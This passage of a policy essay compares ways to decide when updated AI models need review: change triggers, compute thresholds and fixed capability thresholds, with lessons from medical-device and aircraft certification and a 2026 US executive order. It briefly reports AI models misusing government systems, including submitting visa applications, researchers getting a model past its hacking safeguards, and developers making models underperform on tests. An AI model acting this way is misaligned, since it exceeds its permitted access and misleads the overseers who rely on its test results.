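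The other weakness of a last-reviewed rule is that small changes can still add up if the reviews only establish that a product resembles its predecessor. A 510(k) clearance compares a medical device with an earlier one, and the cleared device can then be the reference for the next. DePuy recalled its ASR hip implants in 2010 after many had failed early. In the New England Journal of Medicine, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced the clearance of one ASR implant back through dozens of earlier devices over more than five decades, and each step had looked small enough to clear.

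The FDA issued stricter guidance on changes in 2011, but manufacturers objected that it would enormously increase the number of notifications. Congress withdrew the guidance the next year (Sidley, 2017), and the FDA did not issue a replacement until 2017. A change trigger for AI could meet the same resistance if it sent too many harmless updates to review.

The FDA's newer approach for AI devices is to approve some changes in advance (*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025). A manufacturer submits a plan with the original application. *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* (Vecchione) lists the plan's three parts: the intended modifications, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. Changes within the plan need no further application, but some others still do (Brown and Szewczyk,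 *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

AI companies could borrow this idea. Reviewers could approve the invented company's monthly updates as a group, provided each one stays less than 10 points above the reviewed model, passes a fixed set of dangerous-capability tests and uses only the tools in the plan. The company would then spend less time arguing about individual updates, and reviewers would know in advance which results would end the approval.

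But a device has a stated purpose, so reviewers can ask whether a change affects how well it serves that purpose, whereas a general-purpose model has no such limit. CERRE similarly notes that under European law, general-purpose systems usually lack an initial assessment of an intended purpose with which to compare later changes. A heart monitor retrained on new patients is unlikely to get better at hacking, but a language model trained on more code may well do so. A plan for a general-purpose model therefore has to limit the results of an update as well as list the intended changes, and the limits have to cover tests that seem unrelated to the update's purpose.

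### Modified aircraft

Aircraft makers develop new models from old designs because it is cheaper than starting again, and AI companies keep updating one pre-trained model for the same reason. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves each design with a type certificate, which the maker can amend. If a change is extensive enough to require a substantially complete new investigation, the maker needs a new certificate.

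For changes short of that, the agency applies the changed product rule. A changed aircraft normally has to meet the safety standards in force when the maker applies for the change, but it can keep to older standards if the change isn't "significant". To decide whether a change is significant, the FAA has to consider it together with all relevant earlier design changes. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer keeps its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certificate no longer hold. Older standards can also apply to parts that the change doesn't affect, and in cases where meeting the latest standard would be impractical or add little safety.

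This is stricter than a last-reviewed rule because a large accumulated change triggers newer standards as well as a new review. The AI equivalent would be to test the new version with the best current methods instead of repeating the tests the old version passed.

The Boeing 737 shows how such a rule can fail. The FAA certified the first model in 1967 and approved the 737 MAX 8 in 2017 as an amendment to the same certificate. The MAX had larger engines in a new position, which changed how it handled, and Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. During development, Boeing extended the software to low speeds and raised the limit on how far it could move the tail's stabiliser at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could act on a reading from a single sensor. Faulty readings set it off on two aircraft, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing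 346 people.

The requirement to consider earlier changes together didn't prevent this. An international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that information about MCAS had reached FAA staff in fragments, so they struggled to see how it affected the whole aircraft. The panel recommended changing the rule so that the FAA would evaluate every change in the context of the whole aircraft. The FAA had also allowed Boeing to keep parts of an older system for alerting pilots, on the grounds that replacing it was impractical.

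The MAX shows the risk of late changes. Boeing made MCAS more powerful after its early safety analysis, and an AI company may similarly keep training a model after outside experts have tested a snapshot. Tying the reference to an exact version would help in both cases, because the later version would count as an unreviewed change.

The comparison with aircraft is weakest when it comes to reviewing parts separately. Engineers can often show that a new engine doesn't affect the cabin doors, so the FAA can leave the doors out of the new investigation. But one round of training may adjust every weight in a model, and nobody can yet reliably show from the weights that a given ability hasn't changed. An AI developer that wants to skip the full biology tests after a coding update should first have to run a short biology test on both the new version and the stored reference.

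## Government review of new models and who decides when it applies

The FDA can keep an uncleared medical device off the market, and the FAA can stop airlines from flying an uncertified aircraft. Congress had given no US agency a similar power over new AI models when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so the company alone decided who could use the model. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected partners a head start in finding and fixing flaws in important software.

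The White House responded with an executive order. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, traces the order to Mythos Preview's hacking ability. President Trump planned to sign it in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after several technology executives objected. On June 2 he signed a version that SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) describes as narrower than the one planned for May.

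### How the order works

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for advanced hacking ability and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, makes that determination after consulting White House officials and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency.

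The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to the model, and work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who will get it early. This resembles Project Glasswing, except that the government helps choose the partners.

The order's review period of up to 30 days comes before the developer gives the model to the trusted partners, who may have it for some time before the public does. News reports often describe it as a 30-day review before public release. Thirty days is enough for most automated hacking tests. Even on the hardest cyber range of the UK's AISI, GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took less than two days. An eight-week laboratory trial with novices wouldn't fit, but the order doesn't call for one, because its benchmark covers only hacking.

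The order compares a model's score with a set level, not with the previous version's score. It therefore isn't a change trigger, even though a capability jump led to it. It also has no rule for updates to a model already covered, and the process starts only when a developer approaches the government. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or reviews were too short to find the risks.

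### The June restrictions

The framework was due on August 1, but the government intervened in two companies' releases before then. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5, which it had just released publicly, and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy*, an analysis from the Atlantic Council, a think tank. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening.

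The reported cause was that researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 do hacking tasks that its safeguards should have prevented. Mythos 5 had only slightly outscored Mythos Preview on Anthropic's private test of finding and exploiting flaws. The larger change was that the public could now use a model of this class. A trigger based only on the gain over Mythos Preview would probably have missed that change.

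Anthropic replied that other models already on the market could do what the researchers had demonstrated, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. They were comparing the model with the whole market, which is a fair way to judge how much one release adds to the danger. But this has the same weakness as comparing a model with its immediate predecessor. If each developer may match its rivals and go slightly further, there is no limit on how much capabilities can increase in total.

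Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1, after 19 days of negotiation, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved US organisations. In exchange for Fable 5's return, the company had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The Atlantic Council notes that the Commerce Department often explains its restrictions in public but settled this one privately, which left other companies without guidance.

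OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it released the model on June 26 only to a small group of partners. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes these partners as vetted by the federal government. The administration cleared a broad launch by July 8.

The government's disputes with Anthropic also limited its own access to the company's models. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March. In June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that the dispute had affected access at the NSA, the agency that decides which models are covered.

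### The August framework

According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, a White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was final, but gave no details. White House staff went through it with invited companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only companies taking part would get the details.

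Much of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people who described those meetings to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework*. A covered model must be closed-source, meaning the developer keeps the weights private. It must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but neither condition is clearly defined. During the review, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with detailed access logs and limits on which employees can use it. Various administration officials take part, and no single agency is in charge.

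Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to public release. This should reduce the kind of confusion that arose over Mythos Preview's two checkpoints, but it leaves companies less time to fix any problems the reviewers find.

The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and places no restrictions on them after release. Such restrictions would achieve little, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Excluding these models from review before release is a more serious gap. When AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, they found it clearly better at building exploits than the previous best open model. A voluntary American scheme would have little influence over a Chinese developer anyway, but the exclusion also applies to American open models.

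### What "state-of-the-art" compares

A state-of-the-art model is at least as good as the others available, regardless of what its predecessor could do. A hypothetical example shows how this differs from a change trigger and a capability threshold. The best model on the market scores 160 on a hacking index, the change trigger is a gain of 10 points over the predecessor, and the capability threshold is a score of 150.

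| New version | Change trigger | Capability threshold | State-of-the-art |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger improves from 130 to 155 | Review | Review | No review |
| Market leader improves from 160 to 161 | No review | Review | Review |
| Small developer improves from 120 to 135 | Review | No review | No review |

The challenger's 25-point jump is the largest in the table, but it wouldn't trigger a review on a strict reading of "state-of-the-art". A looser reading might include models close to the top. The market leader's one-point update would still be reviewed, even if reviewers had examined almost the same model a month earlier. An unchanged model can also drop out of coverage once rivals overtake it, although it is as useful to an attacker as before.

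If government testers have little time, the market comparison lets them concentrate on models that give attackers something new. But the framework's wording, as Axios describes it, doesn't make clear how this condition fits with the NSA's classified threshold. The challenger might be covered if a model only has to pass the threshold, but exempt if it must also lead the market.

Updates are the bigger problem. Anthropic released four models within two months in the summer, so 30-day reviews of all four would have overlapped. In the autumn, GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardest range in less than half the time GPT-6 Astra needed. Outsiders can't tell whether such an update requires a new review, whether the earlier review covers it, or whether that is up to OpenAI.

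### From self-policing to compulsory reports

By late August, the NSA wanted access to "all" models, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The agency's deputy director didn't say which companies were taking part in the testing programme.

On September 29, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Six AI companies also signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The administration hasn't explained how it will monitor compliance.

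Ten days later, the White House announced its first mandatory requirement for AI companies. Anthropic had disclosed that its models had misused government and other systems. One model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that every AI company must now disclose such incidents immediately and repair the harm, though the White House named no penalties.

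This duty starts only after something has gone wrong, but because it depends on what a model has done, it can expose a problem that capability tests missed. It also covers models that a company is still testing, while the access period in Order 14409 is tied to release.

### The case for secrecy

Classifying the benchmark is easier to defend than hiding the framework. If the tasks became public, developers could train new models on them, which would inflate the measured gain over older models. Published tasks might also show attackers which abilities worry the government most. A company that knew the exact threshold could aim just below it. Even the Atlantic Council, which criticises the process, accepts that some technical details may need to stay classified.

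Fewer people can find mistakes in a classified test. Epoch AI, for example, could find the vague task descriptions in CyberGym because that benchmark is public. AISI disclosed the configuration error in its hardest range, so readers could take it into account. The NSA's benchmark will have errors too. Under the order, agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may not learn enough to challenge them.

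Keeping the framework secret does much less to prevent manipulation now that the companies most able to game the rules have seen them. The public, independent researchers and uninvited competitors still have no access. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted the document published, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. The Center for American Progress also fears favouritism. Officials could delay one company's model while letting a rival release a similar one, and outsiders would have no standard to compare the decisions against.

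The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. AISI's December results suggest that it doesn't prevent all such sharing, because AISI tested OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards off, which would have required the company's cooperation.

The government could publish the definition of a covered model, the rule for updates and the time limits without revealing any of the test tasks. Companies could then plan and the public could check the process, while the benchmark would remain hard to train for.

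### Whether the scheme is really voluntary

The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. Just Security, a legal and policy journal, argued in June that the president couldn't have imposed licensing without authority from an existing statute or a new law. A voluntary scheme avoids that obstacle and took only about two months to set up. It may also encourage companies to share information, which the Atlantic Council warns they may stop doing if what they disclose can be used to restrict their models.

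Critics think the June restrictions removed developers' choice. The Center for American Progress calls the framework voluntary "in name only" because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic when OpenAI accepted the limited launch of GPT-5.6. Conner wrote both that article and the October one, but others share this view. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a de facto preapproval regime.

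Both interventions came before the framework was finished, so they are evidence of government pressure but little evidence of how the August rules work in practice. The pressure probably also varies between companies. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that large technology companies were proposing ideas to keep their federal contracts. A developer with no such contracts has less to lose by staying out. The scheme could therefore be close to compulsory for some companies and easy for others to ignore, so both the complaint about coercion and the Congressional Research Service's worry about gaps could be correct.

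Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Skadden, suggested in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

### Developers, government testers and auditors

The developer can best measure a gain because it has the old and new versions, the results for each task, and staff who know how to get the best performance from both versions. But it also bears the burden of a review, so it has a reason to find that the gain was small. The difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report shows how much the wording matters even when the measurement is sound.

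A government tester doesn't profit from a launch and can run several companies' models under the same conditions. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses CAISI's new name, lists voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for hacking, biological and chemical risks as part of the center's official role. Earlier agreements gave CAISI's parent agency access to major Anthropic and OpenAI models before and after release. This suits oversight triggered by a capability jump better than access only before release, because testers can run the old version again when a new one arrives.

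CAISI has little money for such work. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. One laboratory trial the size of Hong and colleagues' would use almost a fifth of that. Anthropic offered its Glasswing partners free model use worth up to ten times CAISI's annual budget.

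CAISI's independence is also in doubt. It had no permanent head in November and had stopped publishing its research. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials. Two former officials then told the Associated Press that the White House wanted CAISI's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that politics could alter or mute the findings, while others hope that the centre will gain influence and funding. Without published scores, outsiders could not tell whether CAISI treated equal gains by two companies equally.

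AISI is better funded and has kept publishing detailed results. It can't block a US company's release, which may make companies more willing to give it their models. But without legal powers, AISI can examine only the versions it receives and can't require a developer to keep the previous version running for comparison.

An independent auditor can examine a company from the inside, as METR did at Anthropic. But Anthropic's redactions kept outsiders from checking METR's reasoning, so an auditor needs a firm right to see the data and to publish at least its conclusion, including whether the trigger was met.

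The developer could compare every version with the last reviewed one, while a government tester repeats the largest comparisons and a random sample of the others, and an auditor checks that no version is missing. If everybody knew in advance what size of gain triggers review, deciding whether a version had met the trigger would require little judgement. If the trigger were a phrase like "state-of-the-art", whoever interprets the phrase would have most of the power to decide when review applies.

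### Proposals for fixing the process

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on the NSA director, who both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, while leaving the final decision to government agencies. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess.

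The assessors depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA and has been fighting Anthropic in court. They would probably be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure. The Federation also wants NIST, CAISI's parent agency, to publish criteria for trusted partners, so that a company refused early access could see why.

The Atlantic Council proposes making CAISI the lead evaluator, with more funding, and allowing the Commerce Department to restrict a model only on the basis of a written finding from CAISI. The government would publish the capabilities that trigger review, the notice period and a way to appeal, and Congress would write the criteria into law. The Council also argues that the thresholds for review shouldn't depend on what companies volunteer. This change would fix a basic weakness of Order 14409, which lets a developer avoid a determination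 by not asking for one.

The Council proposes that an emergency suspension of a released model require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm, sent to congressional committees within 48 hours, and that it end automatically after 30 days unless the government presents new evidence. The time limit wouldn't have shortened the Fable 5 shutdown, which lasted 19 days. Requiring ongoing harm could also prevent the government from acting on a dangerous jump in a released model until somebody had misused it. For such cases, it would be better to require a finding of likely severe harm, with the test results attached, and to allow a quick appeal.

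The Center for American Progress accepts that the president may need a temporary power to restrict models, but wants Congress to define that power and require disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. These safeguards would help a company contest a restriction after it is imposed. The company would also need a published rule specifying the version used for comparison and the size of the gain that triggers a review, so that it could tell in advance whether an update needs one.

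## Comparison with compute thresholds and fixed capability thresholds

Most laws on advanced AI models apply based on how much computation was used to train a model, not how much it has improved, and address its abilities at a later stage. Company safety policies mostly start with a list of abilities that would call for safeguards, regardless of what earlier models could do.

### Compute thresholds in law

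The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and must also test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The provider can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, or change the threshold.

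California, New York and Illinois set their compute thresholds at 10^26 FLOP. In California, most of the duties apply only if the developer also exceeds the law's revenue limit (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Legislators narrowed an early version of the California bill by raising the revenue limit from $100 million to $500 million and removing models below the compute threshold, according to a California Assembly analysis.

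The 10^26 figure comes from a 2023 US executive order that has since been revoked. Maldonado points out in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that no model on the market at the time had reached that level.

A developer can calculate its total training compute from the size of the model and the training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* gives the output of one Nvidia A100 chip at full speed as 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP a week. At that rate, reaching the EU threshold takes about 53,000 chip-weeks, such as 5,000 chips running for ten and a half weeks. Real training runs need more chip-weeks because chips rarely work at full speed.

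Heim and Koessler favor compute as a first filter partly because it can be measured early and outsiders can check it. In addition, a developer that tries to evade a threshold by cutting compute while keeping the same methods gets a weaker model. Compute also tracks spending, so a high threshold leaves out most small companies. In 2024, at an optimistic rental price, a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million.

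But compute directly predicts only how well a model fits its training data. That fit predicts the model's abilities, which predict its risks, and each of these predictions is imprecise. Heim and Koessler therefore want compute thresholds to trigger notification and testing, and they want capability tests to determine which safeguards a model needs.

They also advise against counting or retesting every fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning adds little to total compute. In the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, it used 14% as much compute as pre-training. Developers fine-tune the same model many times, so having to measure each version would be very burdensome. They would retest at intervals, and whenever a version amounts to a new model family, but not after "minor variations". They don't define "minor", but a change trigger could supply a definition.

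### How the threshold erodes

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^25 in about two years at the slow rate, or in about seven months at the fast rate.

The range is wide partly because the estimates measure different things. The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* looks at how quickly followers can match a level that others have reached. In the post's discussion, one participant called 60 an overestimate but thought 3 was too low, because estimates based on pre-training leave out distillation and post-training.

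Distillation means training a small model on the output of a large one. Maldonado lists it among several ways to get much of a large model's behaviour at a fraction of the cost. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed them. The EU Act's recitals count the computation used to generate synthetic training data, which would include the large model's output, but don't mention the computation used to train the large model.

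Compute thresholds also don't count the computation a model uses to answer. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but spending on answers is clearly growing. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that each year, running the leading models costs 3 to 18 times more, even though the price of reaching a given score falls 5-fold to 10-fold.

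Epoch AI's newer estimate is higher. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) calculates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a science test on which the cost per question fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

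These costs of running models show how soon people with little money can afford an ability that was recently expensive. Open models that run on a single consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. But a regulator can't work out from running costs how far to lower a threshold for training.

The number of models above the compute thresholds is rising. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) cites Epoch AI's figures that at least 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, that only a handful had passed 10^26, and that 239 may exceed 10^26 by 2030. A threshold can therefore cover too many models and still miss efficient ones that may be dangerous. Lowering it would catch those models but also burden more small developers.

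A compute threshold could instead move automatically, for instance by staying at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. This would limit the number of covered models, but a model could drop out of coverage without becoming any safer.

These criticisms count more against using compute as the whole rule than against using it as a filter. A law can still use compute to find the companies that train the largest models, and even Ansari would keep thresholds for that. But *The Closing Window* expects compute-based governance to become infeasible if a single consumer chip is one day enough to train a dangerous model.

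### Fixed capability thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum found in 2025 that capability thresholds are the most common kind in company policies. Companies could in principle limit risk itself, for example by setting a maximum yearly chance of a disaster. Aviation regulators do this using long records of failures, but AI has no such record. The Forum regards capability as a workable compromise because it is more closely related to harm than compute is and easier to measure than risk.

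Another Frontier Model Forum report describes two steps. A model first reaches an "enabling" capability, one that could make extreme harm possible without extra safeguards. The company then decides whether the risk that remains with its safeguards in place is low enough to release the model or continue training. METR found that the typical response in the policies is to add measures against dangerous use and strengthen protection against theft of the model's weights.

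A fixed capability threshold is tied to a specific harm, which helps determine the safeguards a model needs. A model that could help novices make a biological weapon needs different safeguards from one that could speed up AI research, and a ten-point gain on a general index doesn't show which are needed. A fixed threshold also works for a company's first model, which has no earlier version to compare with, and it can't drift upwards through a series of small updates as long as nobody changes it.

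A "fixed" capability threshold is often not fixed in practice. The Forum reports that Microsoft, Meta and Amazon judge how much a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. Microsoft and Meta explicitly include other AI models among those tools. As those models improve, a new one has to be more capable to count as adding anything. The Forum calls the danger "risk creep", because many models that each add a little could together add a lot. Anthropic avoided this in its initial assessments by comparing its models with the situation in 2023. However, a company that keeps to a fixed baseline may fall behind less careful rivals.

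Deciding where to set the threshold is also hard. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, finds that OpenAI's proposed federal law never defines "severe risk", although several of its duties depend on the term. The proposal names four dangers, and nobody has an accepted way to measure two of them, loss of control and AI that improves itself. Khan compares the proposal with a US law on reporting cyberattacks, which still has no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it.

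Even a well-placed threshold needs a test that can show whether a model has crossed it. Poor elicitation can hide an ability, and passing proves little if the test is much easier than the real task. Once leading models master a test, it can no longer show that they are below the threshold, as happened with Anthropic's automated research tasks.

### Six cases

The table applies one rule of each kind to six invented cases. The compute threshold is California's 10^26 FLOP. The change trigger is a gain of 10 index points over the developer's last fully reviewed model. The fixed capability threshold is a score of 160 on the same index, though in practice such a threshold would need its own test of a particular danger.

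| Case | Training compute (FLOP) | Reference and new score | Compute threshold | Change trigger | Fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden leap by a leading developer | 5 × 10^26 | 140 to 158 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Steady climb, five updates of 4 points | 2 × 10^26 | 142 to 162 | At the start only | Third update | Fifth update |
| Large gain from post-training alone | 6 × 10^25 | 145 to 161 | No | Yes | Yes |
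| First model, no predecessor | 2 × 10^26 | None, then 162 | Yes | Can't decide | Yes |
| Rival catching up with the frontier | 8 × 10^25 | 144 to 163 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Small model distilled from a large one | 5 × 10^24 | 166 (large model), then 161 | No | No | Yes |

These verdicts follow from the invented numbers, but real events support some of them.

**Sudden leap.** The compute threshold applies, but it would also apply to a disappointing model of the same size, so it can't detect the leap. The model scores 2 points below the fixed capability threshold. Mythos Preview is a documented parallel for the fixed-threshold and jump columns, because Anthropic judged it significantly more capable than its predecessors but below the threshold for automated research. Outsiders can't check the compute column because Anthropic keeps the size and cost of its models confidential.

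In the steady climb case, all five updates build on one pre-training run, so the compute threshold detects nothing new after the first version. The change trigger fires at 154, and that version becomes the reference. The fixed threshold fires only after the score passes 160. The Forum's warning about risk creep fits this case, but the Forum gives no measured example from AI. The best evidence that small approved steps can add up comes from medical devices.

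Even if the post-training update took 14% of the original compute, the total would be less than 7 × 10^25 FLOP, so California's decision to count fine-tuning makes no difference here. The EU threshold would already have covered the model before the update. Heim and Koessler cite estimates showing that post-training gains can be large, but their figures for fine-tuning compute date from 2024. Companies have expanded reinforcement learning since then, so fine-tuning's share of compute is probably higher now.

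A developer's first model has no earlier version to compare it with, so a rule that uses the change trigger has to require a full review of every developer's first model. The compute threshold formally applies to first models, but a well-funded startup with no revenue would escape most of California's duties. This conclusion is based on the wording of the law, not on a known case.

**Rival catching up.** The change trigger fires because the rival's new model scores 19 points higher than its previous one. It wouldn't fire if the rule compared the new model with the best model on the market. Some companies make that comparison when they choose safeguards under their policies. The Forum reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor has released a similar system without comparable protection, but only if OpenAI confirms that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall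 risk. The rival's model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so it would fall under the EU Act but not the Californian law.

**Distilled model.** The small model is weaker than its parent, so the change trigger records a loss of 5 points. If the company keeps a separate reference for its small models and the last one scored 140, the gain is 21 points and the trigger fires. New York's amendment shows that the gap in the compute column is real. The extra danger, which none of the three rules measures, comes from the low cost of running the model and, if the company publishes the weights, from losing control over it.

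The fixed threshold catches five of the six cases, more than either of the others. But the table assumes that danger begins at exactly 160 and that the test measures it correctly. If danger begins at 155, the threshold triggers too late for the leap and for the fourth update in the steady climb. The main advantage of the change trigger is that it doesn't depend on knowing where danger begins.

### Cost, gaming and outside checks

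| | Compute threshold | Change trigger | Fixed capability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A calculation from existing records | Tests of two versions | Tests of one version, sometimes with experts or volunteers |
| Earliest answer | Before training | Days after a version exists | Days to months after a version exists |
| Ways to game it | Distil a larger model, or spend on answers instead of training | Split releases, or test the old version with better tools than the new one | Choose unsuitable tests, or make the model underperform |
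| Outside check | A cloud provider can confirm chip use | A tester needs both versions | A tester needs the new version and a valid test |
| Small developers | Most stay below it | Affects anyone who updates a model, unless exempt | Affects anyone who must rule out the ability, unless exempt |

The change trigger is especially vulnerable to gaming because the company controls both scores. To avoid a review, it can make the new model look worse or the old one look better. Inflating the old model's score is hard to spot because careful testers also try to get the best out of that model. Readers couldn't detect it from the published scores, but an outside tester with access to both versions could.

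The two capability-based rules are poor ways to decide which companies a law should cover. A small developer would have to test its model to show that the model doesn't need further testing, and some tests are expensive, such as the laboratory trial of novices, which cost $1.9 million. Khan describes audits and evaluations as a "tollbooth" that a startup meets when it enters the frontier tier, and notes that OpenAI's proposal doesn't settle where that tier begins or who pays.

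Heim and Koessler recommend against using effective compute in regulation, even though it seems to combine the advantages of compute thresholds and capability thresholds. One reason is that there is no agreement on which performance measure to use. They consider it better suited to companies' own use, though Anthropic later stopped using it.

### Combining the three

The strengths in the table suggest that a law could combine the three measures. It could use compute thresholds to determine which developers it covers, the size of a capability change to determine when they must retest, and fixed capability thresholds to determine which safeguards apply.

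The EU already combines a compute threshold with risk tiers. The AI Act's compute threshold brings a model under the rules. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *EU’s general purpose AI code*, the code of practice then requires light evaluations at set trigger points and, before release, a full assessment against risk tiers that the developer has defined in advance. A material change can require an updated report. Developers choose the tiers and judge which changes are material, so the thresholds are less settled than the procedure.

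In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed another version in a framework written mainly for the US government. It covers companies that develop models requiring more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a well-funded startup without revenue. A covered company must publish a system card when it releases a model that is "materially more capable" in biology, hacking, loss of control or automated research, or one with materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. The safeguards condition could cover some distilled models.

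The change trigger in this proposal is weaker than the one in Anthropic's own policy. The proposal's trigger compares a model with every covered model the company has previously deployed, whether or not anyone reviewed them, so small gains could add up without a system card. A risk report every six months would limit this problem. The proposal also requires a card only for models released for general access, so Mythos Preview, which went to selected partners, wouldn't have needed one. It sets no fixed capability level, though Anthropic says one may make sense later if dangerous models become cheaper to train.

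With a 10^26 threshold applied to each model separately, the combined scheme does not cover three of the six cases: the post-training gain, the rival and the distilled model. A threshold of 10^25 would cover the first two. To cover the distilled model, the law has to apply to everything a developer releases once any of its models has passed the threshold. A model that an outside company distils would still not be covered, unless that company also trains large models.

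The other problem arises in the steady climb. The change trigger orders a full review at 154 and wouldn't order another until 164. If the test for the fixed threshold is slow and expensive, nobody runs it on the fifth update, and a model above 160 goes on sale without the safeguards it needs. The two rules therefore have to share a margin. If L is the dangerous level and d is the gain that triggers a review, an unreviewed version can be almost d above the last reviewed one, so the safeguards should apply once a reviewed model scores above

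L − d

In this example, that is 150. The steadily improving model then gets safeguards at the third update, and the model that leaps suddenly gets them too. Some models, however, get safeguards up to 10 points early. A smaller d reduces this but requires more reviews. Anthropic used the same reasoning for the sixfold safety buffer in its first policy.

A change trigger could also help with a weakness in OpenAI's proposal, which would require CAISI, the US testing centre, to evaluate frontier models before release. Khan points out that the developer may release the model anyway if CAISI misses its deadline, so the requirement is only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows. CAISI could do a better job on its $10 million budget by giving full evaluations to first models and those with large capability gains, and short checks to the rest.

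Much of the remaining disagreement is about who should update the thresholds. Sexton, at the think tank Third Way, accepts compute as a workable proxy but wants a definition that officials can adjust as capabilities change. Maldonado goes further and wants CAISI to write a capability-based definition in consultation with industry, so that the strictest rules apply to only a few models. Khan's objection to adaptive institutions applies to both proposals. A body that keeps rewriting its own standards can be influenced by the companies with the most expertise, and in the United States, changing a binding rule normally requires public consultation.

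That process takes time, and at the fastest estimated rate a compute threshold becomes outdated by a factor of ten in seven months. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's law into practice, still treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the main decisions ahead. A law with a change trigger would need fewer amendments, because it could fix the size of the gain that triggers oversight and measure that gain from the latest full review. Somebody would still have to replace the tests as models become too capable for them.
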